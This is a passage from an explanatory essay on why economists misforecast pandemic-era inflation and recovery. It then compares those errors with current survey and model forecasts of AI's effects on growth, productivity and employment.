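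This was sensible advice in April 2020, since forecasters could not tell short recessions from long ones and withdrawing help too soon would have done great harm. But a government that followed it exactly would have kept its support in place until output was already back to normal. The OECD's advice followed roughly that timetable. In May 2021 it recommended that 17 of the 21 central banks it advised leave monetary policy unchanged, and it did not tell a majority of member countries (27 of 38) to scale back fiscal support until December. An and Loungani had described insurance against a slow recovery, but insurance against a fast one would have required governments to plan for inflation.

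### From slack to inflation

Economists usually connect output to inflation through the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without pushing inflation up:

output gap = 100 × (Y − Y*) / Y*,

where Y is actual output and Y* is potential output. A negative gap means that the economy has slack, such as idle workers and machines, and firms then have less reason to raise prices. Statisticians measure Y, with errors, but nobody can observe Y*, which economists have to estimate.

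A common forecasting equation, the Phillips curve, is

inflation = expected inflation + φ × output gap + supply shocks,

where φ measures how strongly inflation responds to the gap. An inflation forecast can therefore fail because the gap is wrong, because φ is wrong, or because a supply shock arrives.

Koelle and colleagues found that the OECD had overestimated economic slack in the first half of 2021 in 33 of 38 countries, mostly because of the faulty GDP figures. Chile, Mexico, Czechia, Slovakia and Latvia had some of the largest corrections and were also among the countries where inflation later rose most.

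Economists normally use the unemployment rate to check estimates of the output gap, but it gave no warning during the pandemic. Before then, countries with higher unemployment tended to have larger negative gaps. That relationship disappeared during the pandemic, probably because governments were paying firms to keep idle workers. Loungani and colleagues report that IMF staff expected gaps to stay open until after 2022 and inflation to remain subdued. The staff had also considered that the gaps might be smaller than estimated, but concluded that this would make little difference because φ had become so small.

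Suppose potential output is 101, and actual output is first reported as 97 and later revised to 99.2. The output gap shrinks from −4.0% to −1.8%. If expected inflation is 2% and each percentage point of the gap changes inflation by 0.2 points (φ = 0.2), the inflation forecast rises from 1.2% to 1.6%. A large error about slack therefore produces an inflation error of less than half a point, and the actual errors were several times larger. Either φ must have been much higher than forecasters thought, or supply shocks must have caused most of the errors.

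Economists still disagree about how strongly inflation responds to spare capacity. Bernanke and Blanchard (2023), in *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, note that several economists think inflation responds weakly while an economy has spare capacity and strongly once capacity runs short, so a curve fitted to quiet decades looks flat. Bernanke and Blanchard find, however, that a straight-line relation between labour shortages and wages, fitted to pre-pandemic data, still described American wages well afterwards.

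Forecasters were also inconsistent about potential output. In May 2021 the OECD warned of lasting damage to economies but, in the same assessment, expected "sizeable spare capacity throughout the world" to restrain inflation. Lasting damage lowers potential output and so reduces slack. If the pandemic had cut potential output (Y*) in the example from 101 to 98, actual output of 97 would leave a gap of only −1%. Forecasters who expected lasting damage should therefore have expected more inflation from the same spending.

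### The forecasts of inflation

| Forecaster | Date | Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, average member country | 2020 | Consumer prices, 2021 average | About 1% | Just under 3% |
| OECD, average member country | May 2021 | Consumer prices, 2021 average | Under 2% | Just under 3% |
| Philadelphia panel, median | First quarter of 2021 | US consumer prices, next 12 months | 2.2% | 7.3% |
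| Philadelphia panel, median | Third quarter of 2021 | US consumer prices, next 12 months | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| 36 private US forecasters, median | May 2021 | US core inflation, 2021 | 2.3% | About 4.5% |
| Bond investors | February 2021 | Average US inflation over ten years | 2.2% | About 7% in the first year |

The Philadelphia panel's figures come from *Deep-π*, a paper by the European Central Bank economist Montes-Galdón (2026). The May survey comes from *Why Did Almost Nobody See Inflation Coming?*, a Bulletin article by Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Core inflation here excludes food and energy and uses the price index that the Federal Reserve targets.

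Koch and Noureldin (2023), in *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*, compared inflation in 2021 with the IMF's forecasts from January of that year. Across countries, inflation averaged 1.7 percentage points higher than forecast, whereas from 2010 to 2019 it had averaged about 0.1 points lower. Between January and October 2022, IMF staff raised their forecast for that year by 3.2 points. Koelle and colleagues found that the private forecasts collected by Consensus Economics were about as inaccurate as the OECD's own for its member countries.

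The American panel's forecasts were among the worst. From the first quarter of 2021 to the second quarter of 2022, they were too low by 3.9 percentage points on average, according to Montes-Galdón. The six forecasts cover overlapping twelve-month periods, so they count as far fewer than six independent errors. But the panel was also slow to adjust. Between the first and third quarters of 2021, it raised its forecast by 0.6 points, while the inflation it was trying to predict, already 5 points above the forecast, rose by 0.8 points.

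The panel did much better when inflation fell, with a typical error of only 0.5 points from the third quarter of 2022. Part of that success may reflect the habit of always expecting inflation to return to about 2%, which makes forecasters miss every surge but become accurate once it ends. Over all twelve surveys from 2021 to 2023, the panel's root-mean-square error was 3.1 points, compared with 2.1 for a simple model that predicts inflation from its rate over the previous twelve months.

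Montes-Galdón's own model, a neural network using 122 economic indicators, forecast 3.8% to 3.9% when the panel forecast 2.2%. The model's forecast was closer to 7.3% but still far below it. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the model used revised data and its designer already knew about the surge.

IMF staff were also slow. They raised their inflation forecasts bit by bit, although they had cut their growth forecast by more than six points in one step in April 2020. Koch and Noureldin found that revisions to the Fund's inflation forecasts tended to be followed by more in the same direction, which under Nordhaus's test indicates a failure to use available news.

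Forecasters again stated too little uncertainty. Furman reports that the 36 forecasters together put a 0.5% chance on core inflation above 4% in 2021. Actual core inflation was about 4.5%. Summers (2022) puts it at 4.9% and says the Philadelphia panel saw essentially no possibility of a figure above 4%. Fifteen months earlier, that panel had given practically no probability to the recession that had just begun.

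Federal Reserve officials' forecasts also fell within a narrow range. According to Furman, none of the 18 policymakers expected inflation above 2.5% in 2021. Bernanke and Blanchard add that the Fed policy committee's inflation forecasts changed little between September 2020 and June 2021, although Congress approved $2.8 trillion of extra relief in that time.

### What bond prices implied

Government bond yields also imply a forecast of inflation. An ordinary Treasury bond pays fixed sums, while an inflation-protected one pays more when consumer prices rise. The gap between their yields is the breakeven rate, the average inflation at which the two bonds earn the same. If an ordinary five-year bond yields 1.5% and a protected one yields −1.3%, the breakeven rate is 2.8%. The forecast is imperfect because investors may accept a lower yield for protection against inflation or demand a higher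 one on a bond that is harder to sell.

In February 2021, expected inflation over the next ten years was about 2.2% a year, the highest since 2014, according to the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute. That could still prove right, but after about 7% in the first year, inflation would have to average 1.7% over the other nine.

Bond investors anticipated the rise in inflation a little better than survey respondents did, at least in the near term. JPMorganChase found that expected inflation over horizons such as two years had risen markedly since mid-2020, while longer-term expectations had moved much less. Investors seem to have thought that inflation would rise and that the Federal Reserve would then contain it. Fortune (2022) reported a five-year expected inflation rate of 2.82% in January 2022, just after the annual increase in consumer prices had reached 7%.

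### The economists who warned

A few prominent economists did warn of inflation. On 4 February 2021, as Congress considered President Biden's $1.9 trillion relief plan, the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers compared the plan's size with the output gap in *The Biden stimulus is admirably ambitious* (Summers, 2021). Congressional Budget Office estimates implied that output was about $50 billion a month below potential and that, even without new spending, the shortfall would shrink to $20 billion a month by the end of the year. The plan would add about $150 billion a month, at least three times the shortfall, whereas the 2009 stimulus had been about half the size of the gap it was meant to fill.

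Summers also expected demand to rise because households had saved about $1.5 trillion more than usual during the pandemic, interest rates were very low and vaccines were on the way.

Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, made a similar calculation. He put the output gap at no more than $900 billion and total relief, including December's package, at $2.8 trillion. For the relief to fill the gap without exceeding it, each dollar could raise output by no more than about 32 cents, which he found implausibly low. He thought the new package should be about $1 trillion, according to The Fiscal Times.

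Summers wrote that there was "a chance" of inflationary pressures not seen in a generation, but he did not forecast them and gave no probability or number. Like the OBR's scenarios, his warning cannot be scored, and he would not have been wrong had inflation stayed at 2%. He also agreed with the administration that doing too little was a greater risk than doing too much. He did better than the forecasters in taking high inflation seriously as a possibility when the panel gave it almost no weight.

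Furman later argued that forecasters would have reached the same warning if they had trusted ordinary textbook models. Government support in 2021 came to 11% of GDP. Using standard estimates of how much such support raises spending, he calculated that output in the last three quarters of the year would have had to be 2% to 5% above its pre-pandemic potential. Total spending is output multiplied by prices, so if spending rises by 11% and firms can increase output by only 6%, prices rise by about 5%. Furman admits that other indicators would have helped too. The ratio of unemployed people to job openings, which had predicted inflation better than the unemployment rate before the pandemic, already showed a tight labour market at the start of 2021.

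Data from several countries offer some support for the dissenters. IMF economists Koch and Noureldin found that advanced economies that had announced larger relief packages in 2020 had larger errors in their 2021 core inflation forecasts. Forecasters knew the size of those packages, so they could have allowed for them. But the result depends on four countries (Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States), and Koch and Noureldin caution against relying on it.

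### Right for the wrong reason?

In 2023 Blanchard and Ben Bernanke, who had chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, tested Blanchard's warning with a model. The critics had expected heavy spending to create a shortage of workers, which would raise wages and then prices. In the model, wages depend on expected prices, past losses of purchasing power and the tightness of the labour market. Prices depend on wages and other costs, such as energy, food and goods in short supply. Bernanke and Blanchard estimated the model on pre-pandemic data, then used it to calculate how much each source contributed to the inflation that followed.

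Tight labour markets contributed little to the early rise. Most of it came from prices rising for given wages, above all in commodities and in goods such as cars, where demand had jumped and supply could not keep up. The journal version, *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2025), reaches the same conclusion. According to Axios' *Top economists give clues on what's next for global inflation* (2024), Bernanke and Blanchard found the same pattern in most of the other countries they studied, although the effect of tight labour markets lasted longer and mattered more as the price shocks faded.

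The relief spending could still have raised inflation through the market for goods, although the critics had expected it to do so through the labour market. The model takes the price shocks as given, without explaining their causes, and Bernanke and Blanchard say that strong demand caused some of the shortages and some of the rise in commodity prices. People who could not go to restaurants bought furniture and cars, partly with government money.

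### Supply shocks and the war in Ukraine

Forecasters can fairly say that some of the shocks were unforeseeable. A ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, freight costs soared, and carmakers ran short of computer chips. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 then raised energy and food prices. An OECD analysis in 2022 attributed the rise in inflation over 2020 and 2021 about equally to supply and demand.

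The war cannot explain the first errors, however. The panel's forecast of 2.2% for the twelve months to January 2022, which ended before the invasion, was 5 points too low. Inflation in the median OECD country had reached 5.4% by December 2021. That month the OECD forecast that it had already peaked, at about 4.5%, and would be back at 2% within a year. The war explains the error in that forecast much better, along with the IMF's exceptionally large errors for emerging Europe in 2022.

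Koch and Noureldin found that forecasts for 2021 also had large errors, particularly in the United States and Britain, in core inflation, which excludes food and energy. Furman doubts that broken supply chains were the main cause of the inflation, since factories and shipping companies were handling much more than the year before. When ships queue at a port that is moving record volumes, part of the reason is high demand.

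The paper *Who Saw It Coming?* attributes forecasters' errors to the data used to build their models. Most of that data came from the long calm period that began in the 1980s, when there were few supply shocks and inflation soon returned to normal. Adjusting the models to reflect the experience of the 1970s closes much of the gap between forecast and outcome. Americans over 60, who had lived through that decade, also reported higher inflation expectations from early 2021.

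That diagnosis is reasonable, but forecasters could have used it only if they had known which past period was relevant. The precedent of 2008 made their output forecasts too gloomy, while the 1970s would have helped them forecast inflation. In early 2021, most forecasters' recent experience was of inflation that was too low, and central banks had spent years trying to raise it.

### Forecasts of lasting damage

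Many economists expected the recession to leave output lower for years. "The crisis will cast a long shadow over the world and OECD economies", the OECD wrote in June 2020. It projected that by 2021 real income per person in most member countries would have fallen back to its 2016 level, or to its 2013 level if there was a second wave of infections.

Òscar Jordà, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, and two colleagues studied major pandemics since the fourteenth century and concluded that the American economy could be weak for decades. UC Davis' *Did Economic Predictions of COVID-19 Pan Out?* acknowledges that this did not happen. Jordà's explanation is that the 1918 influenza killed mostly people of working age, while COVID-19 killed mostly the old and so did not leave a shortage of workers. He and his colleagues did not know this when they wrote. He also thinks that policymakers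 had "overlearned the lessons from the financial crisis", when governments had done too little.

Whether the United States appears to have suffered a lasting loss of output depends on which version of the data is used. In January 2020 the Bloomberg consensus was for growth of 1.7% that year. Two years of growth at that rate would have left output 3.4% higher in 2021 than in 2019. The first published figures showed a fall of 3.5% in 2020 and growth of 5.7% in 2021, which left output only 2.0% higher and suggests a lasting loss of 1.4%. The fall in 2020 is now put at 2.1%. With that figure and the same growth in 2021, output was 3.5% higher, and the loss disappears.

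Europe's recovery was more mixed. The average for the OECD, whose members are mostly European, had returned to its earlier trend by the end of 2021, before the war raised energy costs. Britain's recovery fell between the OBR's central and optimistic scenarios of July 2020.

Forecasts for poorer countries were more often too optimistic, and the IMF repeatedly cut its 2021 growth forecasts for low-income countries. In An and Loungani's data on earlier recessions, the IMF's first forecast for the year after a recession began was too high by 2.9 percentage points in low-income countries, more than twice the error in advanced economies. Their advice to plan for a longer recession would have misled a US Treasury secretary in 2021, but it was better suited to low-income countries.

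## Economists' forecasts of how AI will change the economy

The precedent of 2008 misled many forecasters in 2020 and 2021. Economists who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) also work from precedents, mostly electricity, cars and the personal computer, which took decades to raise productivity. Nobody knows yet whether AI will follow that pattern. The most detailed forecasts are for 2030 and 2050, so it is too early to check their accuracy, but readers can already check whether their numbers are consistent and how quickly forecasters have revised them.

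### A survey of 69 economists

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between October 2025 and February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete it.

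The researchers described three levels of ability that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow case, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate case, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid case, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and research that used to take years takes months or days. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

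On average, economists gave the slow case a 39% chance, the moderate case 47% and the rapid case 14%. The median economist gave the rapid case 10%. Respondents had to divide 100% among the three, so anyone who expected less than the slow case had to assign that probability to the slow case.

| Economists' median forecast | Recent value | Overall | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, average 2025–29 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
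| GDP growth, average 2045–49 | | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.0% | About 59% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Labour productivity growth, 2030 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

Labour force participation is the share of adults who work or are looking for work. The overall growth forecast is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts the researchers collected for 2025–29, which lie between 1.9% and 2.1%.

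In the rapid case, the typical economist gave an 80% range of 1.0% to 7.0% for growth in the late 2040s. That range runs from the median of the economists' 10th percentiles to the median of their 90th percentiles, so it reflects the uncertainty each economist stated and mostly leaves out disagreement among them. When the researchers pooled all the economists' distributions, the upper end rose to 8.4%. The other groups expected more growth than the economists in the rapid case, with medians for the late 2040s of 4.0% for superforecasters, 4.5% for the public and 5.3% for the AI experts.

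Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labour force participation in the rapid case to AI, or about 10 million lost jobs. They multiply the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts for 2050 (59.2% and 55.0%) by the 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, which gives 11 million, and round down. But not all of the 10 million would have lost a job against their will, because people can also leave the labour force by choice, for example if their shares have made them rich.

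The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the 69 economists as "leading". Only two came from the researchers' list of well-known names, and 37% had published in one of the top five journals. About 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and continent made little difference, but weighting cannot correct for whatever made those few willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI.

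### What a median of 2.5% leaves out

The overall forecast already includes the 14% chance of rapid progress. If growth averages 3.5% in the rapid case and x otherwise, expected growth is 0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × x. Setting this equal to 2.5 gives

x = (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.5) / 0.86 = 2.3%.

By these figures, the chance that AI will surpass people at most tasks within five years adds less than 0.2 points to the forecast for the late 2040s.

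That formula holds for averages, but the survey reports medians. For example, an economist might expect growth of 2.3% outside the rapid case, with a standard deviation of one point, and give the rapid case a 14% chance. The table shows how this economist's overall forecast depends on growth in the rapid case.

| Growth in the rapid case | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 7% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
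| 15% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| 30% | 2.5% | 6.2% |

A small chance of very high growth barely moves an economist's median forecast, because the median depends on how much probability lies above it, not how far above. An economist who sees some chance of 30% growth can therefore publish the same median as one who expects 3.5%. Something similar happened in March 2020, when the Journal's panel put the chance of a recession at nearly one in two and still forecast growth of 1.2%.

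Taking the median across economists removes more information. The median would have been the same even if the 34 most optimistic of the 69 economists had all forecast explosive growth.

The survey's forecasts of labour productivity, meaning output per hour worked, don't quite fit together. For 2030 the economists' medians were 2.0% in the slow case, 2.5% in the moderate case and 3.2% in the rapid case. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

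0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.5 + 0.14 × 3.2 = 2.4%,

but the median overall forecast was 2.0%, almost exactly the current rate. Medians from different people need not add up, so this does not prove that any one economist was inconsistent. It is what one would see, though, if many of them started from the current rate and made too little allowance for the AI progress that they themselves expected.

By the researchers' own test, 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, were inconsistent because the overall range was too narrow for the uncertainty the economists had stated about the rapid case. For example, an economist who gives that case a 14% chance, with median growth of 3.5% and an 80% range of 1% to 7%, needs an overall 80% range at least 2.5 points wide, even if they are certain about growth in the other two cases.

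In July 2026, hundreds of economists called for immediate action on AI's possible effects on the economy, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). This is consistent with a median forecast close to trend, since people insure against outcomes they think are unlikely.

### Forecasts from almost nothing to 15%

Economists' own published estimates differ by more than the survey medians do. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential papers from 2024 that use the same formula. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points. Roughly speaking, the formula multiplies the share of the economy's costs that AI affects by the average saving on those costs. With invented numbers, if AI affects 5% of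 costs within ten years and saves 15% on them, productivity rises by 0.75%, or about 0.07 points a year. If it affects 25% and saves 35%, productivity rises by almost 9%, or nearly 0.9 points a year, which is almost twelve times as much.

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. They were arguing against predictions from the AI industry, including one of 10–15% a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Yet their baseline is higher than the growth the median economist in the survey expected even with rapid AI progress. They wrote in September 2026, seven months after the survey closed, and described an explosion in AI capabilities as already under way.

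*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by an institute that Anthropic runs, gives three scenarios for 2030 without probabilities. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the substantial one, GDP rises by 8% by 2030 and employment in cognitive work falls by 4%. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Nobody can score these scenarios as a set, which was also a weakness of the 2020 scenarios. They are still useful alongside the survey, because 15% growth is more than twice the top of the typical economist's range for the rapid case.

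Economists do not forecast a sudden break in the economy in the short term. Chinn's *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia Fed's panel expects continued growth and sees little chance of a fall in output. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports similar views among the academic macroeconomists polled in December by the *Financial Times* and Chicago's Booth School. Their most common answer for the start of the next recession was 2029 or later, and they thought its most likely cause would be a collapse in spending on AI.

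### How fast forecasters have revised

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate monthly panel on AI. In the summer of 2025 it asked panelists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. It asked again in April and May 2026, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of panelists who answered both times.

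| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The averages changed little, partly because participants revised their answers in both directions. About 15% raised their answer by more than a full level, and 11% lowered it by as much.

The panelists also forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. AI progressed faster than that. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research group METR, which runs the test, added a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the record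 had risen by nearly all of the amount forecast for the rest of the year.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were too low as well.

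The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, has made bigger revisions. Its researchers moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026 (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, 2026). In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for highly capable AI programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. He meant AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its software engineers than give it up. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had previously given a 50% chance of that happening before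 2029.

Their main reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In August, the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. But this was a single miss, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, so the model may have been less wrong than it looks.

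All three revisions in 2026 went the same way, which under Nordhaus's test could mean that the group was slow to use its evidence. But three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go up or down, and the 2025 revisions went the other way. The November revision also looks more like the IMF's single large cut in April 2020 than a gradual catch-up.

Other people also revised their forecasts after the same report. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their reactions, including those of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also has a section on the many sceptics. Because the revisions all respond to the same report, they add little to its evidence.

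Economists could accept these dates and still barely change their growth forecasts, because they expect rapid AI progress to add little growth. In the survey, expected annual growth in the late 2040s is 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.3% without it, so raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% increases the overall forecast only from 2.5% to 2.9%. Karger and colleagues found that the economists' disagreement came more from their views of what capable AI would do to the economy than from their views of how fast AI will improve. This result assumes that respondents pictured much the same thing when they read the description of rapid progress. If one economist imagined a clever assistant and another a substitute for most workers, some of their apparent disagreement about economics was about AI.

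The disagreement between other groups does seem to be about AI. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that more than half of Anthropic's staff thought AI could do at least four-fifths of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

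Forecasters who predicted AI's abilities well may not predict its economic effects as well. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters in the AI field did well on technical progress by extending straight lines on logarithmic charts, and did worse on politics, the economy and culture, where that method fails. Economists, by contrast, know how economies have absorbed technology in the past, but many of them were forecasting the effects of AI that had already improved by the time the study appeared.

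### The comparison with early 2020

Karger and colleagues' forecasts of labor force participation in 2030 differ by 2.2 points between slow and rapid AI progress, a gap they say "rivals" the pandemic fall from 63.3% to 60.1% between February and April 2020. The pandemic fall was larger, at 3.2 points, and took only two months. AI's would take about five years, but they expect it to last longer.

The better reason to compare AI with COVID-19 is that economists may be repeating a forecasting mistake. In early 2020, cases were doubling repeatedly and specialists were alarmed, but economists' forecasts stayed near trend because the damage had not reached the data. The economists surveyed in 2025–26 estimated that generative AI assisted 3.35% of American work hours in 2024 and forecast 10.1% for 2030, which implies doubling about every four years. If the share doubled every year instead, it would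 pass 25% in 2027 and 50% in 2028, but the difference between the two paths would be easy to dismiss for the first year or two.

Economists may also be relying too heavily on precedent. The most common reason they gave for expecting modest growth was that electricity, cars and computers took decades to show up in productivity. Others pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Both facts are true, but past growth reflects only the causes that have operated so far. In February 2020, American output had not fallen by more than 10% at an annualised rate in any quarter since 1947, yet the pandemic soon caused a larger fall.

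However, it is easy to find past events that surprised forecasters. Choosing 2020 because the shock was abrupt assumes that AI's effects will also be abrupt, which the comparison is supposed to show. Economists who discounted earlier predictions of mass unemployment from automation were right. The pandemic and AI also differ in ways that matter for forecasting.

| | Spring 2020 | AI |
|---|---|---|
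| Start | Dated orders, such as California's on 19 March | No date |
| First official evidence | Jobless claims, published on 26 March | Still in dispute after four years |
| From cause to output | Governments closed businesses | Each firm decides whether to use it |
| Direction | Output and employment fell together | Output could rise while participation falls |
| End | Reopening, with millions of workers on recall | None in sight |

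When the American panels forecast the second quarter of 2020, half of it was over and the cause of the shock was plain. Forecasters of AI's effects may never know that much when they make their forecasts. Their mistakes will also take longer to surface than mistakes about the summer of 2020, which were clear by October. An economist who is wrong about AI may go on publishing forecasts of 2.5% for years without an obvious error.

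The surprisingly quick recovery of 2020 depended on employers calling people back to jobs that still existed. If AI takes over a task, the old job may no longer exist. So the 2020 recovery is no reason to expect workers displaced by AI to return to work quickly.

People alarmed by studies that rate occupations by their exposure to AI may be repeating the mistake behind the St. Louis Fed's 32% unemployment estimate, which counted exposed workers as laid off. An occupation is exposed if AI could speed up or do part of its work, and employers may respond by hiring more people, fewer or the same number. Karger and colleagues found no relation between one widely used set of exposure scores and the occupations that the economists in their study expected to grow.

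### What hiring and productivity figures can show

Economists disagree about whether AI has affected the American labour market yet. Karger and colleagues summarise the main findings. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to others. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI tools. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of American occupations was broadly stable.

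Many economists blame high interest rates for graduate unemployment and suspect that companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs they wanted anyway, according to Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026). Timing alone can't show whether interest rates or AI is responsible, because US interest rates rose steeply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't, as the Danish study did, is a better test, but it can miss AI's effect on firms that don't use it yet. Such a firm may freeze hiring because it expects to use AI soon, or because it is losing customers to a rival that already does.

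Wages have not fallen in the exposed sectors, but this is weak evidence against a drop in demand for workers, because average wages can rise when firms employ fewer juniors. If a firm employs two juniors on $50,000 and two seniors on $100,000, and does not replace a junior who leaves, its average wage rises from $75,000 to about $83,000 without anybody getting a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this combination of falling junior employment and rising wages.

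Weekly jobless claims, the fastest official series, would not detect the problem either, because a firm that decides not to hire a graduate dismisses nobody. Claims also misled forecasters in 2020 because they leave out hires. Jason Furman expects real difficulty in some parts of the labour market and worries more about denial than about exaggeration. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) calls the risks real but uncertain and says that dismissing them could stop people from facing them honestly.

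In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve Board economists reviewed the evidence on AI's effects across the economy up to about June 2026 (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They found small and mixed effects on the labour market. Productivity growth had picked up, but they think the causes probably predate generative AI.

A simple calculation shows why they could hardly have found more. Suppose productivity growth has a known trend and varies around it by a standard deviation of one point a year. If AI adds g points a year, the extra growth stands out from chance by two standard errors after

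n = (2 / g)² years.

In the survey's rapid case, productivity grows 1.2 percentage points faster in 2030 than in its slow case, a difference that would take about three years to detect. The moderate case is 0.5 points faster than the slow case, which would take 16 years to detect. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points would take about 800 years. In practice, detection would take longer because the trend itself is uncertain and agencies revise their figures. By contrast, a fall of 8% in one quarter was clear without a statistical test.

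GDP is also a poor guide because it includes spending on building AI. A new data centre counts as investment whether or not anybody uses it, and Carollo and colleagues describe a sharp rise in such spending, which has pushed up the price of memory chips. Econbrowser puts the biggest cloud companies' planned spending at $500 billion above its 2026 level. The construction boom alone could therefore produce strong growth, and its end could cause a recession even while the tools kept improving.

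### Does adoption set the pace?

The most serious argument for modest forecasts assumes that AI will become extremely capable. Moll and Imas believe it will, but still expect "long and variable lags" before growth responds. On this view, growth depends much more on how fast firms reorganise their work than on how fast AI improves.

A simple calculation supports these forecasts. Suppose AI could do 30% of all work instantly and at no cost, and people still had to do the other 70%. If everyone moved to that remaining work without trouble, output would be 1/0.7 times as large, an increase of 43%. Further improvement at the same tasks could not raise output any more. The remaining question is how long the change would take.

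| Time to adopt | Extra growth each year |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.4 points |
| 10 years | 3.6 points |
| 20 years | 1.8 points |
| 40 years | 0.9 points |

The same technology can produce the greatest boom in history or growth like that of the postwar decades, depending on adoption. Economists in the survey expected slower adoption. Even in the rapid case, their median forecast was for generative AI to assist only 24% of work hours in 2030. Current figures partly support them. Carollo and colleagues found that use is growing quickly among consumers and firms, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

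Furman's example shows how an AI capability can go unused. He believes about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35-person Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it. He considers it a separate and harder question whether a government should replace its staff, partly because young economists learn by doing that work. Hospitals, courts and schools have questions of their own, as well as regulators and budgets that change once a year at most.

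AI may change the economy with less delay than earlier technologies did. Factories had to rebuild around electric motors, whereas an office worker can use AI on a computer the firm already owns. The pandemic also showed that firms can reorganise in weeks, as businesses adapted to lockdowns faster than the Office for Budget Responsibility assumed. But lockdowns left them no choice, and so far only competition forces firms to adopt AI.

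The argument is weakest if AI does not depend on existing firms, because all the delays it describes come from people learning new tools and rebuilding old organisations. If AI systems can run a business with few employees, a new firm can avoid those delays and take customers from firms that are slow to change. The 30% share in the example would also rise as AI became able to do more kinds of work, and at 60% the total gain would be 150% rather than 43%. Growth economists who expect explosive growth, such as those Karger and colleagues cite, also rely on AI speeding up research itself, which would raise productivity in ways that would not show up in a count of assisted office hours. Physical work, power stations and chip factories would still slow growth, and several economists in the survey named those limits.

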